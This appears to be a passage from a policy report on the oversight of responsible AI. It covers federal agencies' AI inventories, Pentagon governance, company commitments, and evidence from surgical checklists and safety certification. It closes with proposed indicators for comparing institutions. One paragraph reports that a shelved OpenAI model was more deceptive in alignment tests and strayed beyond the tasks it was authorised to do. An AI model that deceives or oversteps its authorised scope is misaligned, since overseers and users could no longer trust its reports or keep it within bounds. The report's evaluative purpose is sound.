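GAO first checked agencies' AI inventories in 2023. It reported in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed items they later decided were not AI.

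By February 2026, DHS seemed to have improved. EconoTimes reported that GAO found the required information in the department's January inventory. But in October, in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Both views have some basis. GAO checked whether the required information was in the filing, so "in progress" can count as a complete answer. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford considered whether the public could use the filing to judge a tool's risks.

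An agency's AI inventory can omit whole systems. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. The Government Accountability Office reported in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) that 65 of the 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Those exclusions may be legitimate, but the IRS inventory also lacked AI tools that support criminal investigations, according to ExecutiveGov, so even the IRS did not have a full list of its AI.

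*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined the IRS's records for five AI uses. One had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers said they had done the checks but had not made documenting them a priority.

The managers may well be telling the truth. Five cases are too few to generalise from, and busy data scientists often do more than they write down. But without records, an inspector can't tell a good check from a careless one, and a new employee can't repeat the check. The IRS agreed to standardise its checks and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for completing them or switching the tools off.

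The SBA's problems were more basic. It published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses and identifying none as high-impact. In September its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board, as Bracken reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

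The inspector general also found a pilot that was missing from the inventory. The SBA was using AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans, and in January it had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general considered flagging a loan as fraudulent a high-impact use, but SBA managers disagreed. The inspector general seems to have the stronger case, since a fraud flag could lead to an investigation or prosecution, but the answer depends on what else investigators need before they act. Without the inspection, nobody outside the agency could have debated this, because the public inventory didn't list the pilot.

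The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had spent the past year improving its basic IT systems. That is a fair reason for a small agency to be late with an AI strategy, but it does less to justify starting a fraud pilot before the governance board had met.

### The Pentagon's 64 lines of effort

The Defense Department has far more resources than the SBA and started earlier. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2022 it turned them into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each one to a part of the department, as GAO describes in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). The department does not take part in the public inventory, though it told GAO that it had 378 AI uses in February 2026.

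At the Pentagon, a central office writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the military services and defence agencies have to carry it out. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks they completed was to designate or hire people to lead responsible AI in each part of the department. But *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post summarising GAO's findings, reports that the council meant to coordinate these people did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter.

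Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from elsewhere in the department while it built its own governance structure.

The central office had also filled only three of its 10 authorised responsible AI posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define the council's roles and meeting schedule, and the department agreed. These findings concern how the department organises the work and do not establish whether any particular system is unsafe.

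Staffing is a problem across the government. In their 2025 compliance plans, agencies repeatedly cited a lack of people with AI skills, along with poor data and old IT systems, and some used almost the same words as the year before. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Finding independent reviewers for dozens of tools takes an agency longer than appointing an existing manager as Chief AI Officer.

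In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that emphasises speed and a "wartime" footing, and changed what it means by responsible AI. The term now involves using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Some of those policies are safeguards that AI developers wrote. Supporters can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools. But the change makes progress since 2022 hard to measure, because an official could now meet the department's definition by removing a restriction that others would consider part of responsible use.

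### Scoring companies on their promises

Companies have no equivalent of the GAO, so researchers usually have to judge them by what they publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments, first made in 2023, on matters such as testing and security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

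The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that earned a point. A company with a zero might still guard its weights very well, since publishing the details of its security could help thieves. A company could also score highly by publishing a strong security policy that its staff ignore.

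These scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, as do the company figures from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Disclosure is still worth measuring because others can hold a company to a specific promise it has published. But evidence about conduct has to come from someone with inside access, as when METR compared Anthropic's private and public reports, or from an occasion when the company has to give something up to keep its promise. Two such occasions arose in 2026.

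### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

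OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market after its model failed the company's own test. This is better evidence than a published policy. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

However, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure, so outsiders can't tell how bad the model was or whether earlier models would have passed. The delay was also fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If OpenAI fixed the problem in that time, the system worked as it should, but ruling out a relaxed standard would require both models' results on the same tests. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which also began in November, may help with this, but it began after OpenAI made the decision.

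### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the world could end up less safe.

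The argument is serious because a pause by one company does little good if its competitors release equally dangerous models a few months later, and a safety-minded company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it applies even when pausing would hurt the company's business. If competition is enough to cancel it, regulators and customers could never have relied on it much.

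In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so not every signer can have wanted the pause restored.

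OpenAI delayed one model for weeks, while Anthropic's old policy could have required it to stop indefinitely. No one knows what OpenAI would do if it faced that choice, so the two cases do not show that OpenAI is generally more faithful to its commitments than Anthropic. Either company can also rewrite its own rules, and SB 53 lets developers decide whether their published frameworks include a promise to pause.

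Anyone who now scores Anthropic against its current policy will find no broken promise to pause, just as a relabelled federal tool no longer counts as non-compliant. Researchers could catch such changes by scoring each company against the policy it had at the start of the year and listing every commitment it weakened or removed during the year.

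## Have similar standards in other fields improved results?

An organisation can keep all its promises about oversight and monitoring and still not reduce harm if the practices have little effect. Few researchers have tested whether such practices reduce harm from AI. Surgeons, factory managers and accountants have worked under comparable rules for much longer, and researchers have studied how those rules relate to deaths, injuries, pollution and the quality of company accounts.

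### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, whether antibiotics were given in the past hour and a count of sponges. Like many AI oversight rules, the checklist is inexpensive and mostly involves stopping to check.

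In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements in those months. Besides the checklist, each local leader received a report on the hospital's weak points, and the researchers visited every site. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

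The overall fall in deaths also looks large compared with the improvement in the steps that Haynes and colleagues measured. They tracked six basic precautions, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, or about 225 more patients in every 1,000. At the original death rate, only three or four of those 225 would have died, yet deaths fell by seven per 1,000. Part of the difference may come from patients who received more of the precautions than before, but not all six. Better teamwork may explain more of it, but the study couldn't measure how well teams held their briefings.

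Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. The Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, which made a much larger test possible. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over a three-month period before adoption and another after it, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

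### Why Ontario's result was so different

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist badly. They self-reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought such figures implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province also did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die.

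The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. By the formula used earlier for the sepsis tool's error rate, detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would take about 294,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so a useful benefit is quite possible. But detecting a halving of deaths would have taken fewer than 7,000 operations in each period, so low statistical power can't explain the difference between Ontario's result and the original one.

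The first result may also have been inflated. People often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish their results. Some of the checklist's supporters, including one who had helped introduce it across Canada, rejected the Ontario study. In a reply published by Longwoods, they objected to the study's methods and feared that it would harm patients.

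Later evidence is more favourable than Ontario's, but it isn't conclusive. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues' *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports a trial that introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff completed the whole checklist, and by 7.5 percentage points when the researchers included operations with incomplete checklists. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. The trial randomised only five units, and the share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% without the checklist to 55% with it, though the fall in complications remained after adjustment for this.

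*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, found that the WHO's surgical checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. *Safety of surgery*, a review of meta-analyses, found that they consistently linked the checklist to lower death and complication rates. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and the review rated overall confidence in the results as "critically low".

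The surgical safety checklist probably does some good where teams use it properly. Where a ministry requires it and hospitals report their own compliance, the benefit is probably much smaller than the 2009 figures suggest. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance without any clear fall in deaths, so a high share of cases reviewed may not show that AI oversight is working.

### Do certificates make workplaces safer?

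OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. It closely resembles the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 because certification depended on a firm's procedures rather than on a low injury rate.

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is misleading if safer firms are more likely to seek certificates. In an invented example, the injuries per 1,000 workers are:

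| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Similar uncertified plants | 50 | 45 | −10% |

After certification, the certified plants have a third fewer injuries than the others, but they already had a fifth fewer beforehand. If they had followed the general trend, their injuries would have fallen from 40 to 36. They fell to 30, so the reduction attributed to certification is about 17%. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without certification.

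Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) analyzed certification records from 1995 to 2016 and US injury data in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* Sites that sought certification to the OHSAS 18001 safety standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, and certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%.

Danish data point the other way. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower than the other workplaces' two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so nearly all of the difference existed before certification. The adopters may have been safer all along. They may also have made improvements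 while preparing for the certificate, in which case the standard helped but the study's "before" measurement was taken too late to detect it.

Selection can also make a certificate look worse than it is. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents. Certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but nearly 13 times the rate of fatal ones. The certificates are unlikely to have caused the higher death rate, since firms doing dangerous work have more reason to seek certification.

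The largest study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024), followed 14,377 certified firms and 11,338 similar uncertified firms in Alberta, Canada. Injuries that cost working time fell 14% more in the certified firms. But disabling injuries, a broader category that also counts workers moved to modified duties, fell only 3% more. Some firms may have become better at finding light work for injured people instead of preventing injuries. That probably doesn't fully explain the results everywhere, because Viswanathan and colleagues found that US cases involving job transfers or restrictions fell by 24%. In a separate evaluation report, McLeod also warned that certification might indicate a safer firm without making it safer.

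Results vary by industry in ways that are hard to explain. In Ontario, Macpherson found that certification under a similar programme reduced injuries in construction but not in other industries. A newer Ontario programme had almost the opposite pattern. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for four years and found 19% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing, excluding COVID-19 cases, but no clear reduction in construction or health care. In South Korea, *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between certified workplaces and similar uncertified ones, although the certified ones had a more safety-friendly internal environment.

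Together, these studies suggest a modest average benefit, with the best estimates ranging from no reduction in injuries to a reduction of a fifth. A buyer can reasonably treat a safety certificate as weak evidence that a firm has a good safety record, even if the certificate did not cause that record.

### Certified firms that ignore the standard

The evidence on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is similarly mixed. *Covenants with weak swords*, an analysis of more than 3,000 US facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did, even though the standard has weak monitoring and sanctions. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that adopting the standard also improved facilities' compliance with government regulations. But their later paper, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014),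 found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own rules are, so a voluntary standard that works in one country may fail in another.

Certified firms also differ widely, which an average does not show. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review research in which firms adopted ISO 14001 and similar standards mainly to look legitimate, without making them part of daily work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and a certificate does not show whether it has happened.

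Firms in the Canadian safety programmes needed an audit score of 80% to pass, and injury rates differed clearly between those that barely passed and those that scored 96% or more. Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* attributes most of the difference to six of the audit's 14 elements, including hazard assessment, inspections, training and incident investigation. Knowing that a firm passed doesn't tell us how well it did on those six. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have the same limitation, and nobody has yet worked out which of that standard's controls matter most.

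### Section 404 and the cost of checking

Financial controls have stronger enforcement. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. A typical control is a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

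Smaller companies could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares, so researchers could compare them with similar companies that had to comply. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that the rule led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. It also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. More conservative accounts are a sign of better reporting but not direct evidence of less fraud.

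Congress later permanently exempted these smaller companies from the auditor's check. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that this saved them $388 million in audit fees over several years. They also estimated that companies lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to fix weaknesses that an auditor would probably have made them disclose. The second figure is less certain because the researchers had to predict which companies had hidden weaknesses.

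The two studies support different conclusions about whether the full rule is worth its cost for a small company. Iliev studied the early years, when companies were still setting up their controls, so the cost may have been unusually high. Both studies are relevant to AI. Managers who assess their own controls miss or conceal some problems, but an outside check has fixed costs that are hardest to afford for small organisations, such as the rural hospitals that can't afford to test a tool on their own patients.

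### What the successes had in common

The clearest success in this literature is a programme led by Peter Pronovost to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with antiseptic and took a few other precautions that block the route by which bacteria enter. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. How each step prevents infection is well understood, but the programme's study compared results before and after, so the exact size of the fall is open to doubt.

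Some AI practices directly prevent a specific error. For example, checking that a hospital's laboratory and sepsis tool use the same units prevents the tool from misreading results because of a unit mismatch. Requiring a qualified human to review the output prevents errors much less directly, because the reviewer first has to recognise the error, and experiments show that reviewers often don't.

Feedback is harder to provide for AI. An infection appears within days, and the ward can count it. The hospitals in the 2009 checklist study also learned where they were falling short before they started using the checklist. A hospital can get fairly similar feedback on a sepsis tool if it follows up its patients, though small changes take months to detect. An employer may never get comparable feedback on a hiring tool. Suppose the tool lowers a qualified woman's chance of an interview from 20% to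 18%. Over 10,000 such applicants, 200 women lose an interview, but neither they nor the recruiter can tell which women were affected.

Inspections seem to matter most when they can expose an organisation's failures. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that US workplace inspections that ended in penalties prevented injuries at manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers. These inspections also prevented types of injury that the broken rules didn't cover, perhaps because a fine made managers pay more attention to safety in general. Ontario's hospitals, by contrast, tracked their own use of checklists.

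AI oversight currently looks more like Ontario. New York City waits for complaints about hiring tools, and METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. But AI could meet this condition more easily than a factory can. A tester can slip known errors into a reviewer's ordinary caseload without warning, whereas a factory inspector can't stage an accident to test a guard rail. Software can also record every decision, so an inspector could choose past cases at random to check.

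The evidence that staff acceptance improves results is weaker than often assumed. Urbach and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and so were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it late, although the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm. Still, a practice that depends on people paying attention is unlikely to work if they think it is pointless. The developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study welcomed logging but resented documentation, so acceptance may depend more on the particular practice than on staff's general attitude.

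These conditions come from comparing a few successes and failures that also differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the outcome figures. They are still sensible guesses about what to build into an AI standard.

### Is AI too different?

In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue that AI has much in common with earlier innovations, and that organisations should borrow from fields such as human rights and online safety instead of starting again. They think general processes, such as continuing risk assessment and disclosure, will often outlast rules for a specific technology. For example, they note that drafting of the EU AI Act began before generative AI became prominent, so the Act may struggle with its effects.

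This is a reasonable case for borrowing, but the team's method can't show that the borrowed practices work. The team selected insights by a "repetition test", meaning advice that experienced practitioners give again and again. Experts also repeated the claim that checklists halve surgical deaths, so repetition is weak evidence that a practice works. Most of the team worked at Google, which would have to follow any resulting framework, and companies usually find flexible processes easier to follow than detailed rules.

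The opposite view is that these comparisons mislead because AI changes too fast. The human body will be much the same next year, so a step that prevents infection now will keep preventing it, but a vendor can replace the model inside a hospital's tool overnight. The Ontario safety programme took four years to evaluate, and an AI system may go through several versions in that time.

A useful precaution can also become harmful as AI improves. This rarely happens in surgery, where counting sponges is worthwhile even when the surgeon is excellent. But human reviewers who remove errors from a poor AI tool can add errors to a very good one, so if a study finds human review effective this year, its finding may not hold for the next model. In a single day, a faulty update can also reach every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a careless surgical team endangers only its own patients.

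These objections apply most strongly to borrowing numbers from other fields. OHSAS 18001 may have cut injuries by 20%, but that is no reason to expect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to do the same for AI errors. The objections apply much less to practices that don't depend on how the model works, such as keeping records, testing a tool again after each update and giving a named person the power to switch it off.

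Experience in other fields also shows how people behave under a standard, which AI does not change much. Institutions that volunteer for a practice and receive training and attention tend to get better results than those ordered to adopt it, and institutions that report on themselves tend to report success. If a pilot at a few enthusiastic hospitals finds that a new form of AI oversight halves errors, a health ministry that makes the practice compulsory should expect a smaller gain.

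## Which indicators could be compared across institutions?

To find out how much smaller the gain was, the ministry would need the same measurements from every hospital. An indicator is a measurement with a stated numerator and denominator that people can use to judge whether a practice works. Organisations already publish many numbers about responsible AI, but most of those numbers wouldn't help the ministry much.

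### Why the usual numbers are weak evidence

The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly overview of the field, includes a survey of business leaders in 2024 and 2025. Between those years, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Organisations' average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, on a scale from 1 (basic practices exist) to 4 (comprehensive practices are fully operational). Yet the share reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%, and among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

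The new policies may have achieved nothing, prevented harm while firms used more AI, or helped firms notice incidents they would previously have missed. A maturity score can't show which of these happened, because it comes from a questionnaire about practices. A manager who has just set up an AI committee can honestly give a higher score even if the firm's tools make as many mistakes as before.

The number of staff trained is no better, since wrong advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial.

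Raw override rates have the advantage of coming from logs of real work, but two institutions can have the same rate even if review removes errors at one and adds them at the other. Suppose two hospitals use a tool that gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong, and reviewers at each hospital override 500 outputs, or 5%. At the first hospital, 400 overrides correct errors and 100 replace right answers with wrong ones, so 200 errors remain. At the second, 50 overrides correct errors and 450 replace right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 900 errors, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

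### Eight indicators that would be more useful

The indicators below are this report's own synthesis, not an existing standard. They rely partly on seeded tests, in which testers plant known errors in the ordinary workflow. The last column shows which part of the four-part test (specified, feasible, verifiable and effective) each indicator helps to assess.

| Indicator | Numerator and denominator | Data source | How it can mislead | Part of the test |
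|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | AI uses found by an outside search that are also in the inventory / all uses the search finds | Contracts, software licences, network logs, interviews | The search and the inventory may miss the same tools | Feasible |
| Errors caught | Planted errors that reviewers catch / all planted errors | Seeded tests | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Effective |
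| Wrong overrides | Correct outputs that reviewers override / correct outputs in a sample | Second opinions from experts who can't see the AI's answer | The experts may be wrong | Effective |
| Speed | Total days from failure to detection / failures detected; total days from detection to correction / failures corrected | Logs and incident files | Failures that nobody has found don't count | Effective |
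| Reconstruction | Decisions an outsider can reconstruct / decisions sampled | Stored records and model versions | A well-documented decision can still be wrong | Verifiable |
| Appeals | Appeals decided on time / appeals filed; decisions reversed / appeals decided | Appeal files | People don't appeal if they can't find out how | Feasible (decided); effective (reversed) |
| Serious harms | Confirmed serious harms / AI-assisted decisions, times 100,000 | Incident reports, outcome records, complaints | A low figure may mean that nobody is looking | Effective |
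| Withdrawals | Uses paused or withdrawn after failing a check / uses that failed a check | Test results, dated copies of the inventory | An institution can avoid failures by not checking | Effective |

Inventory coverage comes first because an institution can't monitor a tool it doesn't know it has. If an outside search finds 50 AI uses and 40 of them are in the inventory, coverage is 80%. If many institutions still have low coverage after a reasonable time to prepare, the more demanding requirements probably aren't feasible for them yet.

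Institutions should publish both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they override correct outputs. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error but also overrides every correct output. Readers can also combine the two figures with the AI's own error rate to tell whether review removes more errors than it adds.

One comparable indicator is how quickly institutions detect and correct failures. The Epic sepsis model's failures took about three years to detect, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original version four years after that. An average correction time that covered only completed corrections would leave those organisations out, so institutions should also publish the number and age of failures they have not yet fixed.

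The share of decisions reversed on appeal is the hardest of these figures to interpret. A reversal rate of 60% could mean that the original decisions were careless or that the appeals panel was unusually willing to admit mistakes. A rate of zero could mean that every decision was right or that the panel upheld decisions regardless of merit. An outside team could check by having experts re-decide a random sample of cases, including some that nobody appealed, but this would take about as much work as deciding those cases the first time.

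Withdrawals are reported as a share of failed checks because an institution whose tools all work has no reason to switch any off. If five tools fail a check and the institution pauses four, it should have to explain why the fifth is still in use.

### The institution with fewer reports

Suppose institution A reports 40 incidents per 100,000 decisions and institution B reports 10. A looks four times as bad. But A detects 80% of its incidents and B detects only 10%. Dividing the reported rate by the detection rate gives the true rate:

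A: 40 / 0.8 = 50 per 100,000

B: 10 / 0.1 = 100 per 100,000

Institution B has twice as many incidents as institution A but reports a quarter as many. A regulator that ranked institutions by their reports would send its inspectors to A instead of B, and B could improve its ranking further by looking for incidents less carefully.

To make this correction, a regulator needs the detection rates. Testers can estimate the rate for errors by planting some, but they can't do this for patient injuries, so for harm they need another method, such as comparing two independent sources. Suppose institutions A and B each make 100,000 decisions a year. A's staff report 40 incidents, and an outside team searching A's records finds 20, of which staff had already reported 16. This gives a detection rate of 80% and suggests a true total of about 50. B's staff report 10 incidents, and the outside team finds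 40, of which staff had reported four. This gives a detection rate of 10% and suggests a total of about 100.

These estimates are rough. B's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, which puts its true rate between about 43 and 250 per 100,000. A's true rate could be between about 44 and 68, so B is probably worse, but the ranges overlap. With ten times as many decisions and incidents, the ranges would be about 47 to 54 for A and 75 to 135 for B, which would be enough to rank B as worse.

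The method also assumes that the two sources miss incidents independently. If staff and the outside team both tend to overlook patients whom the sepsis tool never flagged, their findings will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. The correction is still much better than comparing raw reports, which in effect assumes that every institution looks equally hard for incidents.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. An automated monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026 alone because it collects news stories in many languages. Neither total has a denominator, such as the number of decisions made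 using AI. An increase could come from more harm per decision, more use of AI or more press interest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sensibly presents the harm totals it calculates from such records as lower bounds.

### Definitions, case mix and small numbers

Institutions can also count different things under the same name. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". The OECD definition that Stanford HAI used for its survey results covers only events that led to harm. A hospital with five injuries and 45 near misses would report 50 incidents under Wei and Heim's definition and five under the OECD's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds this inconsistency across the field and notes that some schemes classify incidents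 by cause and others by harm.

Institutions could compare their counts of injuries and near misses if they recorded the two separately, under one written definition with worked examples. This takes staff time, and an institution that changes its definition can no longer compare its new figures with its old ones.

A different mix of cases can reverse a ranking even when everyone uses the same definition. In this invented example, hospital Y handles many more difficult cases than hospital X:

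| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in easy cases | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Errors in hard cases | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 5,000 (8%) |
| Errors in all cases | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 440 of 10,000 (4.4%) |

Hospital Y has a lower error rate than hospital X on both easy and hard cases, yet its overall error rate is more than twice as high. A fair comparison applies each hospital's rates to the same mix of easy and hard cases. If half the cases were hard, the error rate would be 5.5% at X and 4.4% at Y. Someone has to grade the difficulty of each case before the result is known, which takes time and expertise. Hospitals would also have a reason to grade borderline cases as hard, so an outsider should regrade a sample.

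Even with better definitions, rates of serious harm are hard to compare across small institutions because each makes too few decisions. A rural hospital that makes 2,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, with a true rate of 50 serious harms per 100,000, should expect one serious harm a year but has a 37% chance of none. A hospital with twice that rate still has a 14% chance of none. Zero harms in 2,000 decisions rules out only rates above about 150 per 100,000, three times the rural hospital's true rate.

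Small institutions can pool several years of results and publish the margin of error, but the tool may go through several versions in that time. They would learn more from seeded tests, because testers can plant as many errors as they need, though a small hospital may need outside help to prepare the cases.

### When two assessors disagree

New York's officials and the state Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies and reported very different counts of possible violations. An indicator that depends this much on who checks can't be used to compare institutions. Measuring how often assessors agree is also the most direct way to test whether a requirement is specified, and none of the eight indicators tests that.

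Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when the thing being counted is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement (Pₒ) with the agreement that chance would produce (Pₑ), given how often each assessor uses each label:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) shows how much this matters. Two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations had responded to AI incidents. For the label "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 291 records, or 97%. But one annotator used the label three times and the other eight times, so chance alone would have made them agree on 96.4% of records:

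κ = (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 0.17

Two raters agreed on about 97% of records for one label, but there was only one record to which both applied it. They also agreed on about 97% of records for the label "incident investigation", which they used much more often. Chance agreement for that label was 72%, and kappa was 0.88. Serious harm will usually be rare, so two inspectors could agree on 97% of cases and still disagree on nearly every case where either of them finds serious harm.

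Training and clearer rules can help raters agree. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 incidents in which AI services failed, two raters labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, then discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. In a later check on 31 incidents, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.

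Those raters only had to choose among four technical causes, and judging harm is harder. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm, but only moderate on how the AI had failed and on which incidents counted as worst cases. An inspector deciding whether a harm is "serious" has to make a similar judgement.

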